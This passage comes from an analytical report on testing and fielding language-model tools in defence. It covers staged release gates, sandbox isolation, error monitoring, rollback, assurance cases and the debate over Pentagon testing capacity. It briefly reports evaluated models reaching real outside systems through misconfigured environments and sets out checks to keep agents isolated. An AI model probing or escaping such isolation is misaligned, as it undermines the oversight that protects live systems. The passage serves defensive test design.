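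A specific warning, such as "this cargo description appears in none of the retrieved records", shows the analyst what to check, whereas a banner that reads "AI can make mistakes" on every answer does not. But false warnings can lead people to ignore true ones. Testers should include both true and false warnings and measure whether analysts respond less to them on the last day of the test than on the first.

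### Training the reviewers

Training should use the tool's real errors. Analysts review a batch of answers, find out immediately which ones were wrong, and see the passage that would have revealed each error. They also need to see which correct answers they rejected, because otherwise the training may replace automation bias with under-reliance.

Testers can measure the effect of a training course by giving analysts one set of cases before it, another just after it and a third some months later, with different errors in each set. If analysts catch 50% of the errors before the course, 80% just after it and 55% three months later, an annual course isn't enough. A comparison group that takes the course later helps separate the effect of training from that of practice.

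A new model can make some of what analysts have learned out of date. They may have learned that the old version confuses ships with similar names, but the new one may get names right and misread quantities. The programme should repeat a short planted-error test after each change of model and update the training examples. If limited release starts with trained users, their results will probably be better than those of the untrained users who come later.

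Charnetzki and Pomales also ask whether users might lose skill at the tasks they hand to the system. An analyst who no longer reads manifests may be unable to judge whether the system's answer about one is correct. Working some cases regularly without the tool keeps users in practice, and the programme would notice a loss of skill early if their scores on those cases fell.

### Labels that stay on AI-derived text

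The report on the Chinese ship was "formatted like any other", according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, and commanders treated it as accurate. A specific label that stayed on the text might have led somebody to ask about the cargo sooner.

The label "Produced with AI assistance" is too vague. If most reports carry it because AI corrected their spelling, readers can't use it to find the one whose central claim came from a chatbot. A useful label applies to a specific claim. For the ship it might have read: "Cargo identified by a language model from a manifest and signals intelligence. No analyst has confirmed it against the original records." It should also record the tool, its version and the name of anyone who later checked the claim. Some readers won't have clearance to see the underlying intelligence, so the label may be their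 only indication of how much evidence supports the claim.

Labels are easily lost when an analyst copies a sentence into a slide, a second model rewrites it, or an operations officer reads it aloud. If each of four hand-overs preserves 90% of the labels, about 66% remain at the end. The software should print the label in the text, store it as data attached to the claim, and block any export that drops it. Testers can check this by sending 50 labelled claims through the unit's normal software, including the AI formatting step, and counting the labels that remain.

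A lost label can also make one error look like two sources. If the false report enters the document collection, the next analyst who asks about the ship may get an answer that cites it as confirmation. Testers should put an earlier AI-derived report into the collection along with the records it came from, and check that the tool doesn't count it as independent evidence.

The officers who read the reports need testing as well. Testers can give two groups of officers the same mix of true and false reports, with labels for only one group. The labels work if the officers who see them ask for checks on more of the false reports than the other group does, and still act on the true ones. If they set aside every labelled report, the labels have caused under-reliance. A label such as "checked by an analyst" can instead cause over-reliance, because an officer may take it as proof and skip the check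 that would have found the error.

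## Releasing in stages, and what contractors' trials have shown

A trial with planted errors uses cases that testers have prepared. Live work also brings late reports, overloaded servers and people who use the tool in ways nobody planned. A programme can move a system towards live work in stages, each followed by a gate, which is a decision point with written conditions. Someone other than the contractor should decide whether the system has met the conditions.

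| Stage | What it can newly reveal | What opens the next gate | What sends the system back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated test environment: a copy of the stack with no route to live systems | Basic faults and dangerous actions, without risk to real work | Prepared cases meet the acceptance thresholds, and the isolation holds | Any unplanned outside connection, or a missed threshold |
| Replay of past work: the stack processes old cases with known answers | Faults that the unit's real documents cause | The thresholds hold on cases the contractor has not seen | A group of errors with one cause |
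| Shadow operation: the stack runs on live work, but nobody acts on its output | Delays, broken data feeds and new subjects | Output is accurate and arrives on time for several weeks | Late or missing output, or more errors than in replay |
| Small trained group on low-stakes tasks | How people use, correct and misuse the output | Few errors survive review, and users keep to the intended use | A leak, or misuse that the programme can't stop |
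| Field exercise | Effects of lost connections, fatigue and other equipment | The unit does its job with the tool and without it | Staff act on old output, or can't work when the tool fails |
| Wider release, in steps | Rare faults, and the habits of less experienced users | Each step stays within its limits before the next begins | A serious incident, or a rising error rate |

After a repair, testers should repeat every earlier stage that the repair could affect. A new label on a button may need only a quick check, but a change to the document search requires repeating the replay stage.

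### Keeping a test inside the test environment

In 2026, models under evaluation reached real outside systems because testers had misconfigured the environments. Testers should therefore test the isolation separately before loading the model. An agent may try any connection that the software allows, and it cannot reliably tell a simulated supplier from a real one. Because a prompt telling the agent to stay inside the simulation does not enforce isolation, the network itself should block every connection except those on a short approved list.

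Engineers can check the barrier by trying to reach a public website, the headquarters' email server and the live document store from inside the environment. They should repeat the check after every settings change, because someone who opens a route to install software may forget to close it. If the range shares an exercise network with other units or allies, engineers should check those groups' outside connections too.

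A rented model runs on the vendor's computers, so the test environment needs one outside connection. That connection should carry only requests to the model and its answers. If the system includes web search, as GenAI.mil does, testers can replace the search with a stored set of pages.

Test data can also do harm if it gets into live systems. Nobody using a live intelligence database would know, for example, that a report of launchers at a port had been invented for a test. Testers should label each invented report as test data within its text, and give test accounts no passwords that work on live systems. They should store the logs outside the test environment, where the system under test can't alter them. Someone has to watch those logs during the test and have the authority to stop it at the first unexpected connection.

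### One summariser through the gates

In this example, whose figures are all invented, the intelligence summariser described earlier serves a headquarters that handles ten batches of reports a day. A summary has a serious error if it misstates or leaves out a fact that specialists marked as essential. For the first three stages, the programme allows at most 8 summaries with serious errors in 300, which is few enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. Because analysts will review the summaries in use, the programme also sets a stricter limit for serious errors that remain after review.

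In the isolated environment, engineers try 60 outside connections. The network blocks 59, but one reaches a software-update server. They close that route and try all 60 again before they load the model. The summariser then makes 5 serious errors in 300 batches that specialists wrote for the test, few enough for it to move to the next stage.

**Replay.** On 300 real batches from the spring, the summariser makes 21 serious errors and fails. Thirteen occur because this headquarters sends corrections as separate messages, and the summariser reports the original and the correction as two events. None of the invented batches contained a correction, because the specialists who wrote them had not thought to include one. After the contractor changes how the stack links messages, the summariser makes 6 serious errors on 300 different batches. The two sets use up 60 days of the headquarters' records.

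Replay has to recreate what the analysts could have known at the time, so testers must remove every document that arrived after the original deadline. Otherwise, the summariser may take an answer from a later report. Testers must also review old summaries before using them as the answer key, since they contain the analysts' own mistakes. Changi General Hospital, one of the civil organisations in the Singapore pilot, had historical patient records, but the AI Verify Foundation reports that they still needed some new annotation before automated testing.

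**Shadow operation.** For 30 days, the summariser processes each live batch while analysts write their own summaries as usual. It makes 7 serious errors in 300 batches, which is good enough, but 21 summaries arrive after the deadline and the programme allows only 8. Most of the late ones fall between six and seven in the morning, when other users load the same server. Testers could not have found this in replay because they ran the old batches one at a time. The contractor adds capacity, and over ten more days only one of 100 summaries is late, which meets the same 5% standard.

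The analysts should not see the summariser's output during this stage, so that their own summaries remain an independent comparison. Specialists also need to check the batches where the analyst and summariser agree, because both may have relied on the same wrong report.

Shadow operation works less well for agents. A logistics agent can record the order it would have placed, but no supplier replies, so the agent can't continue as it would in real use. Testers can compare its first action with what the staff did, but they need a simulated supplier to test the rest of the job.

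**A small trained group.** Twelve trained analysts use the summariser to write notes that brief the next shift. The next shift also has the original reports, so a mistake usually wastes a few minutes. Over 30 working days, the analysts write 1,800 notes. Specialists check a random 400 and find 2 serious errors that the analysts missed. The programme allows up to 3, which would support a rate of missed serious errors below 2% if the notes were independent. Because the same 12 people wrote them all, the notes are not fully independent and the assurance is somewhat weaker.

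The logs contain 63 requests to summarise reports in Arabic, although the intended use covers only English and French. The analysts turned to the tool because they had a backlog and it produced fluent text. The programme has to block these requests or test the summariser in Arabic. It chooses to block them, and testers confirm that the block works before the next stage.

During a five-day field exercise, controllers cut the connection ten times. The programme requires staff to switch to writing summaries by hand within ten minutes, and they do so nine times. The other time, the screen keeps showing a four-hour-old summary with no time on it, and an officer briefs the commander from it. The contractor adds a clear time and a warning, and the staff meet the ten-minute limit in all ten outages of a separate drill.

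The programme expands from 12 users to 60 and then to 600, with a month at each step. At five requests per user per day, the first group makes 1,800 requests in its month, so a fault that occurs once in 10,000 requests has only a 16% chance of appearing. With 600 users, the same fault will appear about twice a week.

If prompts are independent, testers need about 92,000 of them for a 99.99% chance of seeing, at least once, a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time. In an article for the AI Verify Foundation's report, Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing firm Guardrails AI estimates that about 10,000 prompts would be enough, but that many would give only a 63% chance.

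The staged approach takes a lot of specialists' time. If each batch takes an hour to prepare and mark, the isolated tests and the two replays alone take 900 hours. The Singapore pilot was much smaller. Most of its testers used a few hundred cases, and many projects needed 50 to 100 hours in total over two to four weeks. Seven of the 17 applications were still in beta or open only to selected users, so limited release is already common in civil practice. Thirteen projects struggled to find or make suitable test data, which suggests that a defence programme should start collecting past cases before the contractor delivers anything.

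### The Army's command-and-control prototype

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is a US Army platform that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders with real-time data. Anduril, which makes drones and military software, won a $100 million contract in 2025 to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies. Anduril said its prototype was working in a battlefield test eight weeks later.

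On 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote in an internal memo that it should be treated as "very high risk". According to Reuters' account of the findings, carried in BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance, and the platform kept no log of what users did. It also hosted outside companies' applications that had not gone through the Army's security assessment. One had 25 high-severity vulnerabilities, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment, some of which may have been minor.

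Pomerleau reports in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* that Chiulli also wrote that there seemed to be a "rush" to add capabilities without real oversight.

The memo was about security, not the accuracy of a language model, but the same faults would undermine any language-model tool on the platform. If a search can open every document, a summary may include material its reader is not cleared to see. Without a log, investigators could not trace a false report to its cause.

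Anduril replied that the memo was an outdated snapshot and that it had already dealt with the concerns as part of normal development. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, described the memo as part of a process for sorting and reducing security weaknesses. The Army told Breaking Defense that it had mitigated several of the risks.

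These replies are compatible with the findings. Reviews of prototypes are meant to find faults, and quick repairs are a good sign. However, a system should pass a gate only after a repeat review of the repaired version, ideally by the people who found the fault, and not on a statement that the fault is gone.

Anduril's website described a live-fire exercise in Colorado in which soldiers fired 26 howitzer missions with the new system alongside crews using the old one. The company wrote that one team struggled with delays while the other fired in seconds. Comparing the two systems side by side is sensible, but firing speed does not show who can read classified data.

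The Army then expanded the prototype through a series of increasingly large exercises with two infantry divisions, in which soldiers gave feedback to the contractors, according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders*. The programme moved from prototyping to delivery in June 2026. The U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) describes the move as following "operational validations" with both divisions. Anduril now leads the work on the platform's common data layer.

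By August 2026, NGC2 had more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Joe Welch, who oversees the Army's command-and-control modernisation, said each one goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before it enters the operational environment. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) describes a large exercise at Fort Irwin, California, where the 4th Infantry Division had used the platform for a week of simulated battle. In recent testing, monitoring tools had detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether an attacker had compromised it. This is a marked improvement on the platform described in the memo, which had no user logs.

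The exercise also exposed problems that earlier stages tend to miss. Connection problems temporarily cut some soldiers off from parts of the platform. Others kept maps on whiteboards as a backup because they were still learning to use their tablets. An earlier version of the tablet software had made troops enter long passwords repeatedly, in combat gloves, inside moving vehicles. That login would probably have passed a test at a desk. Commanders got the vendors to redesign it so that soldiers log in once.

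Most of this account comes from Army officials speaking to reporters the Army had invited. It is useful evidence about connections, training and security, but it includes no error rates for the platform's AI output. Those rates will matter more as the Army adds AI tools. According to the U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*, Army leaders want these tools to support "human decisions at machine speed".

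### Idle drone boats and falling drones

Anduril's best-known test failures are relevant to releasing in stages because the company has defended its approach to testing in some detail. The failures involve autonomous vehicles and hardware, so they don't show how often a language model errs.

In May 2025 the US Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Anduril's Lattice software. The boats rejected their inputs and automatically went idle, becoming a potential hazard to other vessels in the exercise. Personnel towed boats to shore until nine the next morning. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* relays this account from The Wall Street Journal. The newspaper saw a follow-up report containing warnings from four sailors and a complaint that company representatives had misguided the military. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Anduril's reported failures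 that year also include a counter-drone test followed by a fire.

In November, an Altius drone fell 8,000 feet to the ground during a US Air Force test in Florida, and another spiralled down in a separate test. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* cites an Air Force summary for both crashes.

Other companies' boats have also failed. In a Navy test off California, a drone boat stalled and another ran into it; Saronic had built one and BlackSea Technologies the other. A person with direct knowledge blamed this and an earlier accident on software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and outside autonomy software, according to TRT World's *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China*. Language model systems also combine parts from several companies, and errors in how the parts interact appear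 only when testers run them together.

Anduril responded that the purpose of testing is to find failures. According to Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, the company wrote that "we do fail … a lot" and that more than 200 engineers carry out thousands of tests a year. It said that a software fault left several boats needing a tow, that it fixed the fault before testing resumed, and that large integration exercises are the right place for such faults to appear. Albergotti's *Anduril CEO* (2025) reported that Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, accused established contractors of "fighting dirty".

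The company is right that if a programme has no failures, its tests were probably too easy. But its argument depends on three things that an outsider would need to check.

Trials have to be held where a failure can do only limited harm. Going idle may be safe for one boat on an empty range but dangerous for many boats near other ships. Before launching 30 boats, testers could have tried 2 and then 8, with a tow ready for each. It is unclear from the public accounts whether the Navy and Anduril did something like this.

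A failure count is hard to interpret without the number of tests. Two crashes in 4 flights would be a failure rate of 50%, and two in 400 would be 0.5%. Anduril called the incidents "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests and said Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours, but Reuters could not determine how many of Altius's test flights had failed. Flight hours alone don't give the failure rate per flight.

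A repaired system has to pass enough new tests to show that the fix is reliable. In another Altius trial, Anduril paused a demonstration after checks elsewhere revealed a dangerous recoil in the launch tube. It fixed the fault, and the drone flew successfully two days later. Anduril was right to pause, but one successful flight by itself rules out only a failure rate above 95%, at 95% confidence.

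Learning from failures is also harder with language models, because their mistakes are less obvious than a drone crashing on a range. If a summary loses the word "possibly", for example, nobody will notice unless someone compares it with the reports. A contractor who wants to test language models quickly and learn from their mistakes therefore has to pay experts to look for those mistakes.

### Monitoring after release

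Testing continues after release because users, documents and opponents change. The CDAO says test results should guide what data a programme collects and labels next, as well as the decision to field. If a third of a summariser's errors come from one unit's abbreviations, the next batch of test cases and the contractor's next fix should cover those abbreviations.

Monitoring depends on logs detailed enough to reconstruct an answer, which the contract should already guarantee. In the Singapore pilot, four of the 17 projects had trouble because testers couldn't trace what happened inside the application. Military logs may be as sensitive as the intelligence itself because they contain analysts' questions. The programme should set separate limits on access to the logs and decide in advance how long to keep them.

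**Sampled expert review.** Specialists can't check everything that 600 users produce, but they can check a random sample to estimate the error rate and a targeted sample of risky cases, such as summaries of contradictory reports. Errors in the two samples need to be counted separately, because the targeted one will contain more by design.

Suppose users produce 15,000 summaries a week, normally with errors in 1%, and specialists check 100 at random. Chance alone would produce three or more errors in a week's sample about four times a year, so three errors are not necessarily cause for alarm. A more reliable test is to raise an alarm at nine or more errors in the 400 summaries checked over four weeks. This gives a false alarm only about 2% of the time and detects a rise in the true error rate to 3% about 85% of the time. However, if the rate does rise to 3%, users will produce 1,200 more wrong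 summaries than usual during those four weeks.

Faster signals are useful even if they are less exact. The AI Verify Foundation suggests looking at where users ignore or overrule the output. If analysts used to rewrite 10% of summaries and now rewrite 25%, someone should read the rewritten ones that day. A falling rewrite rate can mean that the tool has improved or that analysts have stopped checking, so testers should compare it with the results of a short test using planted errors.

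**Incident reports.** Users need a quick way to report a bad answer, preferably a button that attaches the log. The programme should also ask for reports of near misses, in which a reviewer caught a serious error before it left the section. Analysts will report less if reporting gets them blamed. The number of reports is not an error rate, and it may rise after training because people notice more errors.

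Each report needs an owner and a deadline. A false claim that has already gone to a commander might need a response within the hour, while a badly formatted table could wait a week. The person who receives the reports should have the authority to turn off the affected function without the contractor's agreement.

Rollback means returning to an earlier version that worked. Version pinning means keeping the system on a named version, so that the vendor's next release takes effect only when the buyer chooses it. Pinning only the model is not enough, because the standing instructions, search index, filters and reasoning settings can each change the output. The programme should therefore save a record of the whole combination.

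Staff should rehearse a rollback before they need one, because the vendor may have retired the old model, or the new search software may use a format that doesn't work with it. If no earlier version is available, staff may have to fall back on document search without a model, or on the manual work they practised in the field exercise.

A rollback does not correct what people have already read. If a faulty version ran for four hours and produced 1,200 summaries, the programme has to find them in the logs, warn their readers and check whether anyone has copied them into other reports. Testers can include this in the rehearsal by picking 20 summaries and timing how long staff take to reach every recipient.

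Pinning a system to an old version may leave it with a security weakness that the vendor has repaired in the new one. Programmes sometimes have to install a security update before they finish the full set of tests. They can run a short set first, limit the system to low-stakes tasks and finish the rest over the following days.

### When only the model changes

A programme should decide in advance which regression tests to run when a new model is the only change to the stack.

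| Test | After a change of model alone | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, correctness, refusals and admitting missing evidence | Repeat in full | The model writes the answers |
| Edge cases, rewordings and old failures | Repeat in full | The new model may fail under different conditions |
| Hostile instructions in documents | Repeat in full | Resistance to one attack may not carry over |
| Agents' use of tools | Repeat in full, in isolation | The new model may choose different actions |
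| Search quality | Keep the old result, unless the model rewrites the users' questions for the search | The search software has not changed |
| Output format, citations and connected software | Repeat in full, mostly by automated tests | A small change of format can break the next program |
| Speed and load | Repeat at peak volume | The new model may be slower or write more |
| Model judges | Check again against experts | A judge may miss the new model's mistakes |
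| Access controls and logging | Short check | The software is the same, but its connection to the model is new |
| Users' detection of errors | Short test with the new model's own errors | Users know the old model's habits |
| Field exercise | Repeat only the affected parts | The unit's drills remain valid unless timing or behaviour during an outage changes |

Contractors often adjust the standing instructions to suit a new model. That is a second change, so testers should run the new model with the old instructions first and then with the new ones.

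Much of this can run automatically. The CDAO recommends connecting test tools to the software that manages models, so that a new version triggers its test plan and the results stay attached to that version. But the office's own collection of test tools started with image recognition, and a programme that uses language models needs tests for text.

The new version should then go through replay and a short shadow operation before any analyst relies on it. The small trained group can get it first while everyone else stays on the pinned version. If the trained group finds a serious fault, the programme has to withdraw the new version from only 12 people.

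The old and new versions should process the same cases, because error totals alone don't show which errors were fixed or introduced. Suppose the old model makes serious errors on 9 of 300 replay batches and the new one on 7. If only 2 of these errors are common to both, the new model has fixed 7 and introduced 5. A difference of 7 to 5 could easily be chance, and the new errors may be worse. If one of the five new errors is a summary that names the wrong side as the attacker, the programme should keep the old version in use until the contractor has repaired the fault and testers have checked the repair on fresh cases.

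## Deciding whether to field, and how long to take

At each gate, someone decides whether a system is ready for the next stage. The decision to field it is broader. Whoever makes it has to weigh all the results together, allow for the tests that nobody ran, and take responsibility for what happens next. Test reports alone aren't enough for this, because they don't explain why the results justify the intended use.

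An assurance case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. It opens with a claim about that use, divides the claim into steps, gives the evidence for each step and lists what the evidence does not cover. Engineers in the nuclear and rail industries write similar documents, called safety cases, to show that a plant or a rail line is safe to operate.

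### A short case for the summariser

The intelligence summariser in the earlier staged-release example, which uses invented figures, has finished its field exercise, and the programme wants to open it to 600 analysts. The claim might read: "For the next six months, 600 analysts may use version 3 of the summariser to write shift notes from reports in English and French."

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Stated gap |
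|---|---|---|
| The summariser seldom makes a serious error | 6 errors in 300 replayed batches and 7 in 300 live ones | All the batches came from quiet months |
| Analysts catch most of its errors | 2 missed errors in 400 checked notes | The same 12 trained analysts wrote all the notes |
| An error that gets through does little harm | The next shift has the original reports | Nobody has measured how often the next shift opens them |
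| Staff can work without the tool | They switched to manual work within ten minutes in all ten outages of a drill | No outage in the drill lasted more than an hour |
| The programme will notice if the tool gets worse | Specialists check 100 summaries a week | Over four weeks, they would miss a tripling of the error rate about one time in seven |

An independent reviewer should now look for flaws in the argument. Its weakest step is the claim that analysts catch errors. In live work, about 2.3% of summaries had a serious error before review, and about 0.5% of the checked notes still had one afterwards. If the two samples are comparable, the 12 analysts caught roughly four in five errors. But they were trained and worked in a quiet month, so untrained or busier analysts may catch fewer.

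In a crisis, more reports contradict each other and deadlines are shorter. If the error rate rises to 5% and analysts catch only half of the errors, 2.5% of the notes will be wrong, which is above the programme's limit of 2%. At 3,000 notes a day, that is 75 wrong notes a day instead of 15. The case's step about harm weakens at the same time, because a busy shift has less time to open the original reports. A shortage of time can therefore make both of the case's safeguards fail, even though they appear to be separate.

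The programme can run a trial with planted errors, a crisis deadline and analysts who have had no special training. It can narrow the claim, for example by switching the summariser off when more than 20 batches arrive in a day. Or it can leave the gap open and ask someone with enough authority to accept the risk in writing.

The possible decisions are yes, no, and yes with limits. A "no" should include the evidence that would change it, or the contractor won't know what to repair. A "yes" should apply to a named version and have an end date, since a new model makes part of the evidence out of date. For this case, a limited yes is reasonable: only trained analysts use the system, they use it only for shift notes, and it switches off automatically on busy days. Software should enforce as many of the limits as possible, since the first users ignored the written limit on languages.

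The commander of the headquarters should sign, because the commander answers for the mission. Neither the contractor nor a programme manager whose main duty is to deliver on time should sign. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, makes commanders and agency heads accountable for keeping the use of AI lawful and consistent with civil liberties. Commanders can fulfil that responsibility only if they see the reviewer's objections in full and can refuse without the programme's permission.

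### American and British guidance

In December 2024 the CDAO released a toolkit for teams that develop or deploy generative AI. According to the CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024), the toolkit has questions and assessments for every stage of a product's life. It shares much of its content with an older toolkit for AI in general, and adds 33 tools for risks specific to generative AI. A prescreening guide helps a team decide whether generative AI suits the task. For example, a team that only needs to count entries in a database may find that an ordinary query is enough and can't hallucinate.

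The answers to the questionnaire can supply evidence for an assurance case, but they do not show why that evidence is sufficient. The CDAO also calls the toolkit a technical resource, so it has less force than an instruction.

The toolkit's current status is uncertain. The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, told the CDAO in its January AI Acceleration Strategy to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the new policy. On 13 November 2026 the department renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office. Current programmes and contracts continue, as ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports, and the office's public resources have moved to a new website. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* reports Marine Corps guidance that the change in terminology does not alter responsible-use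 rules. Before writing the toolkit into a contract, a programme should ask the office which version applies.

Britain relies more on a binding directive. The Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its policy on dependable AI, in November 2024, and its teams must follow the first part. The policy covers a system's whole life and requires the main parts of the ministry to appoint Responsible AI Senior Officers. These officers have to make sure that teams do the work, a responsibility that a toolkit leaves unassigned.

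### Who checks the case

If the contractor writes the assurance case and nobody else examines it, the case will probably be too favourable. The contractor gets paid when the customer accepts the system, the programme office has a schedule to keep, and the unit wants its new tool. The contractor can make the case too favourable without lying, by choosing which gaps to mention. Independent testers need their own test cases, full access to the logs, a budget that the programme can't cut and a manager outside the programme.

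The main independent check on American weapons is the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which oversees operational tests and reports to Congress. In May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to drop every function the law did not require and to cut its staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (30 June 2026) describes the results.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
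| Authorised civilian posts | 89 (May 2025) | 30 (June 2025), then 45 (January 2026) |
| Posts for land warfare | 19 | 4, then 5 |
| Posts for cyber assessment | 10 | 5, then 9 |
| Programmes under oversight | 265 (fiscal 2024) | 173 (fiscal 2025) |

The totals for civilian posts are sums of GAO's figures for each team. Although the list of programmes shrank by about a third, the load rose from about three programmes per post to nearly four. Some officers told GAO that they now oversee programmes outside their expertise. They also said the cuts made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. Access to test data suffered for about two months when work stopped on a support contract. But GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes.

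Fast-track programmes get particularly little oversight. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of about 110 of them in February 2026, although it had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand this work. Its staff told GAO they were concerned that the armed services might choose the fast track to avoid some tests.

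These findings are about weapons and do not show how well anyone tests language models. But DOT&E is also responsible for DoD Manual 5000.101, which was to cover generative AI once procedures had matured. With half its former posts, the office has less time to develop those procedures.

By August 2026 DOT&E had also removed its public reports from its website, including some that had been available for years. Readers now need a Defense Department access card to see them. According to Military Times, the department says foreign adversaries could use AI tools to build detailed profiles of US military weaknesses from the reports. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected that publication helps get critical faults fixed before they hurt service members. The law requires the office to publish its annual reports online.

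The Pentagon's concern is reasonable in principle, but adversaries have had years to copy the older reports, and the office could remove sensitive details from new ones. The restriction also stops allied buyers and outside researchers from comparing a contractor's claims with an independent test.

### Ten AI projects under review

GAO's next review, published on 14 October 2026, was about AI itself. GAO surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, whose purposes included identifying targets and processing surveillance. The department has six tenets for responsible AI, covering matters such as oversight, verification and monitoring. Most of the projects had at least begun to follow them, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

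Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment. This may be a good sign, because a hazard analysis is supposed to find risks. Three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after release, which is more worrying. Four said their project's requirements did not match the tenets. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten officials are too few to give a reliable rate for other projects.

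The central team for responsible AI is also very small. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the team had 3 of its 10 posts filled in February, and that 29 of the 64 actions in the department's own plan were incomplete in April. A working council meant to help projects share solutions did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials said this was partly because the team was busy writing guidance for generative AI.

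ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that the Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and address the staffing. The Pentagon had done neither by 22 October. Officials had told GAO they were unlikely to fill the empty posts during a reorganisation.

The team's place in the department is another weakness. The team belongs to the former CDAO, which must, under the strategy, rank AI projects by speed and impact. That office reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, who also runs the board for removing barriers to AI. The same chain of command therefore pushes projects to move faster and advises them on when to slow down. An independent reviewer for a summariser should come from outside that chain of command.

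### The argument for speed

In the January strategy, Hegseth describes military AI as a race and instructs the CDAO to arrange with vendors that the newest models can be in use within 30 days of public release. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, may waive any requirement not set by law. The list of "blockers" includes testing and certification, along with contracts, hiring and security approvals. In a January speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said the department would now treat such barriers as operational risks.

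The board can't waive the operational tests that Congress requires for major weapons programmes. A language-model tool is often too small to count as a major programme, so most of its test requirements probably come from department policy, which the board can waive.

The first argument for this policy is that rivals will not wait. An army that plans more slowly than its enemy may lose people as a result, and an assurance case for the old method would also be weak. Hegseth concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely a system's behaviour matches what people want from it. The strategy does not estimate either risk.

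Proponents also argue convincingly that users find faults that testers miss, such as the Army's long passwords. The strategy calls for giving operators AI, collecting their feedback within days and sending out updates faster than an enemy can adapt. A programme that waits for a perfect laboratory test delays what it can learn from users.

Delay also leaves worse tools in use. Suppose users produce 15,000 summaries a week, and the old model makes serious errors in 2% of them and the new one in 1%. Every four weeks of extra testing would mean 600 more summaries with serious errors. Where people have no tool at all, they keep spending time on work that AI could speed up. Emil Michael, the under secretary, said AI could cut the drafting of a report to Congress from 200 staff hours to five, Fortune reported. If that held for all of the roughly 1,400 reports Congress required in 2020, it would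 save more than 20,000 hours a month. His figure is one official's example, not a measured average, but even a tenth of that saving would be worthwhile.

Memorandum 11 adds presidential authority to the push for speed. It orders agencies to make the most advanced models widely available "without delay" and to remove "unnecessary barriers". But it also makes assurance one of its four pillars. It gave the defence secretary, the director of national intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit standard methods for testing AI. The methods may stay secret, because the memorandum calls for publication only where appropriate.

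### The argument for taking longer

In their August article on the Pentagon's AI policy, Kane and Chaudhry call the removal of old barriers overdue and necessary. They don't object to speed itself, but they say the department has not built the capacity to evaluate what it now buys. On 1 May it raised the number of AI vendors cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in test staff or facilities.

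Kane and Chaudhry's best argument is that if nobody has mapped how a model fails, operators will learn from experience not to trust it and will stop using it. A rushed release could then slow adoption. This is plausible, but they give no data on abandoned tools, and the number of people using GenAI.mil has grown quickly. So far the best-known failure, the false report on a Chinese ship, came from too much trust. Kane and Chaudhry also warn that fluent answers with precise coordinates can make operators defer to the model.

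They also point out that the department missed its own July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects. Removing requirements therefore did not by itself produce results on time, though this does not show that more testing would have helped.

The 30-day target for putting new models into use comes from the January strategy and does not appear in the public text of Memorandum 11, though they attribute it to the memorandum. The public text also assigns the work on test methods to named officials, though they write that the memorandum names no office responsible for assurance. There is a classified annex, so the public text may be incomplete. Their criticism about money is better supported, because the memorandum sets aside no funds for the work on test methods.

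In September three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for investigations by inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies. Besides the ship, their letter cites press reports that an AI targeting platform used outdated map data in a strike on Minab, Iran. The senators argue that no intelligence report should go out with errors made by AI, especially if it could lead to action against a nuclear-armed state, and that "Move Fast and Break Things" may suit social media but risks grave miscalculations in military operations. Gulf News notes that the material they released does not independently establish either failure. The Minab report, if it is right, concerns old data in a targeting system, so it is not evidence of how often language models err.

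A Chinese aircraft designer has warned about AI inventing radars, which suggests that other countries face the same faults. Copying a rival's schedule brings no advantage if the rival fields a tool that miscounts launchers.

### Where they part

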